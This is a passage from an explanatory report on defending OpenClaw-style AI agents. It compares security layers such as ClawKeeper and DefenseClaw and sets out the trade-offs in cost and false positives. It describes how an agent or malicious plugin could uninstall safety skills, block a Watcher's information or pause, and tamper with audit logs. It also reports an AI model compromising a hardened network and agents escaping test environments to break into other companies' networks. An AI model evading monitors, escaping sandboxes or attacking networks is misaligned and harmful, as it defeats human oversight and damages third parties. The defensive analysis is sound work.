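- **Data flow integrity:** sensitive data goes only to authorised destinations.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant text from outsiders does not change the agent's decisions.
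- **Tool integrity:** every skill, plugin and script does only what it declares.

The third property, judgment integrity, has a formal definition. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision on request *q* after reading data *d*, and let *δ* be added text that should not affect a correct answer. Judgment integrity requires *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*), where *d* ⊕ *δ* is *d* with *δ* inserted. If the office assistant compares two suppliers, a line in one quote that calls its author "the accountants' favourite" must not affect the ranking.

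Qu and colleagues rated eleven systems on these properties. None fully guarantees judgment integrity or tool integrity. CaMeL, which builds a program from the user's request, fully guarantees the first two properties, but it assumes that tools do what they declare. The other five general-purpose defences, including Progent, make the same assumption. The five OpenClaw defences limit malicious tools to some extent, but their protection against misleading text is weak or absent.

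A company that combines CaMeL with a sandbox would still have gaps in its protection. Even if CaMeL correctly chooses the invoice-matching tool and passes it the right file, the tool can misuse anything the sandbox lets it reach. Neither CaMeL nor the sandbox protects the assistant's judgment about which supplier is better.

Each property also has a drawback. An agent that plans without reading outside text does badly at tasks whose next step depends on that text. For data-flow rules, someone has to write a policy for every tool, which is impractical for a marketplace with thousands of skills. Judgment is the hardest to protect, because the agent has to read the supplier's quote to assess it.

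These ratings come from reading designs, not from running attacks, and the middle rating, "partial", covers a wide range. SeClaw is rated partial on all four properties, yet attack success rates against it ranged from 21% to 52% in SafeClawArena.

### ClawKeeper and DefenseClaw

Two products for OpenClaw try to cover most of the functions. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a skill that gives the agent security rules, a plugin that checks and logs the agent's behaviour, and a "Watcher". The Watcher is a second OpenClaw agent that receives a live copy of the session and can have the first agent pause and ask the user. DefenseClaw, described in Cisco's *Features*, puts a separate program between OpenClaw and its tools, and a proxy between OpenClaw and the model.

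| Function | ClawKeeper | DefenseClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Scheduled checks for risky skills | Skills, MCP servers, plugins and code, before installation |
| Gating | Pauses for the user's confirmation | Blocks dangerous tool calls |
| Intent enforcement | No policy for each task | No policy for each task |
| Configuration monitoring | Hashes of three important files | Rescans skill and plugin folders after changes |
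| Extension shielding | Mostly rules and monitoring | Writes policies for a separate sandbox |
| Anomaly detection | Searches logs for suspicious patterns and unusual activity | Alerts based on rules and classifiers |
| Audit logging | Local log file | Local database, with export to other systems |
| Threat intelligence | Known vulnerabilities | VirusTotal and Cisco's cloud service |
| Remediation | Corrects unsafe settings | Quarantines, disables and restores extensions |

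Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, using the model GLM-5. Two people judged each result. ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% of the attacks in every category, while seven rival products each covered at most three categories and stopped 45% to 70%. One of them, SecureClaw, stopped 65% of attempts to tamper with settings.

These results favour ClawKeeper, because its developers designed the test. With only 20 attacks in a category, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. The main comparison gives one score for the whole system, so it doesn't show what each layer adds. It also includes no set of ordinary tasks for measuring the false-positive rate.

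Cisco's feature list has no test results. By default, DefenseClaw's proxy starts in "observe" mode, which records problems but blocks nothing. The default policy lets extensions on an approved list skip scanning. It blocks other extensions only for high or critical findings. At that threshold, Cisco's skill scanner caught 6.5% of malicious skills in a test that supplied only their instruction files. A stricter template also blocks extensions for medium findings and scans those on the approved list.

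### What protects the layer itself

A security layer reads private messages, holds credentials and can stop or change an agent's work, so an attacker who controls it may gain more than one who controls the agent.

**Separation.** Liu and colleagues warn that a single malicious instruction could make an agent uninstall a safety skill. The Watcher avoids this because it runs as a separate process. But it gets its information from plugins inside the agent it watches, and it relies on that agent to pause itself. A malicious plugin with the same privileges might block both the information and the pause. A payment gateway doesn't have this weakness if it alone holds the bank token.

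**Privileges.** DefenseClaw stores its audit database and settings in the user's home folder. An agent running under the same account could normally change both unless a sandbox prevents it. The company should run the layer under a different account and give each part only the access it needs. For example, a scanner needs to read skills but doesn't need the bank token.

**Updates.** One Watcher can run on a server, supervise many agents, and install skills and plugins on them. This makes it quick to distribute a new rule, but an attacker who took over the server could distribute malicious code just as quickly. DefenseClaw's proxy also depends on LiteLLM, a third-party component. The layer's own components need the same signing, version pinning and review that it applies to other people's extensions. Updates should go to a few agents before the rest.

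The Watcher also updates its own memory and skills as it encounters new attacks. In a simulation, its success rate rose from about 90% to 95% over 100 cases. An attacker could use this ability to teach the Watcher bad lessons, so it needs the protections that apply to any agent's memory.

**Stored secrets.** DefenseClaw's proxy handles every prompt and response, and its optional cloud classifier may also receive private text. Cisco's example settings file refers to an access token by name, which keeps the token itself out of copies of the file. The security layer's credentials should be separate from the agent's, so replacing a stolen agent token does not disable the alarms.

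A company can test the separation by logging in with the agent's account and trying to stop the layer, edit its rules and read its secrets. Each attempt should fail and raise an alarm somewhere the agent can't reach.

### A hardened network that did not hold

All this separation works only if the agent can't break through it. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate areas for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated machine for administrators, and security software on the computers. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI hadn't planted a route for an attacker.

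The model's goal was to gain administrator control of the research area, and it succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

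The conditions helped the models in several ways:

- They ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that public versions have.
- A setup error let them reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials.
- No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
- One built-in Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked recent security updates.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

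AISI told the models to break into a network and didn't test whether they could escape a sandbox. More direct evidence about sandboxes comes from April, when AISI ran OpenClaw in one and the agent still worked out the institute's name and an operator's identity. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* also reports that several advanced agents escaped test environments in 2026 and broke into other companies' networks.

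Isolation still stops many attempts. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware but none at the top level, "Elite". Several of the escapes that TechRadar describes happened during evaluations that Irregular was running.

A company should therefore expect a sandbox to limit and delay a capable agent, not to hold it indefinitely. The delay helps only if someone notices the attack and responds in time. SecureClaw checks files every 12 hours, so a five-hour attack could start and finish between checks. After the earlier escapes, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC called for real-time oversight and warned against relying on detection after an incident. The sandbox should also contain nothing the agent doesn't need, including spare credentials and routes to the layer's controls, because a model that escapes can use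 whatever it finds.

The need is likely to grow. Haigh expects openly available models to match these abilities during 2027, and attackers can run those models without the provider's safeguards or monitoring.

### Delay, cost and lost work

Each added check slows the agent, but some slow it far more than others. AEGIS takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check a tool call, so checking 100 calls takes less than a second. Sapien added about two minutes to an average long task, and a person may take hours to respond. A company can save the most time by reducing how often it needs a person or a newly written policy. Removing quick rules saves little.

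Overhead also differs within one product. Liu and colleagues rate ClawKeeper's plugin as the layer with the lowest overhead. The skill uses extra tokens because its rules take up space in the prompt. A Watcher on the user's own machine uses about as many resources as a second OpenClaw agent. Moving it to a shared server avoids that load but sends session data off the machine.

Lost work can add up even when each check seems harmless. If three independent checks each let 95% of legitimate tasks finish, only about 86% finish under all three. If each check wrongly flags 0.4% of legitimate calls, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of 100 legitimate calls rises from 33% with one check to 70% with three. SafeClawArena doesn't measure this loss, because all its tasks test for security failures. SeClaw's users also lose bundled plugins and some settings, which affects only those who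 need them.

Before adding a check, a company can run it on the attacks its existing checks missed and on a few hundred of its own ordinary tasks. For the office assistant, a second language model that reads the same emails may catch few of the missed attacks and interrupt more Friday payments. A lookup in the supplier register would probably catch more of the attacks, and it takes a fraction of a second.
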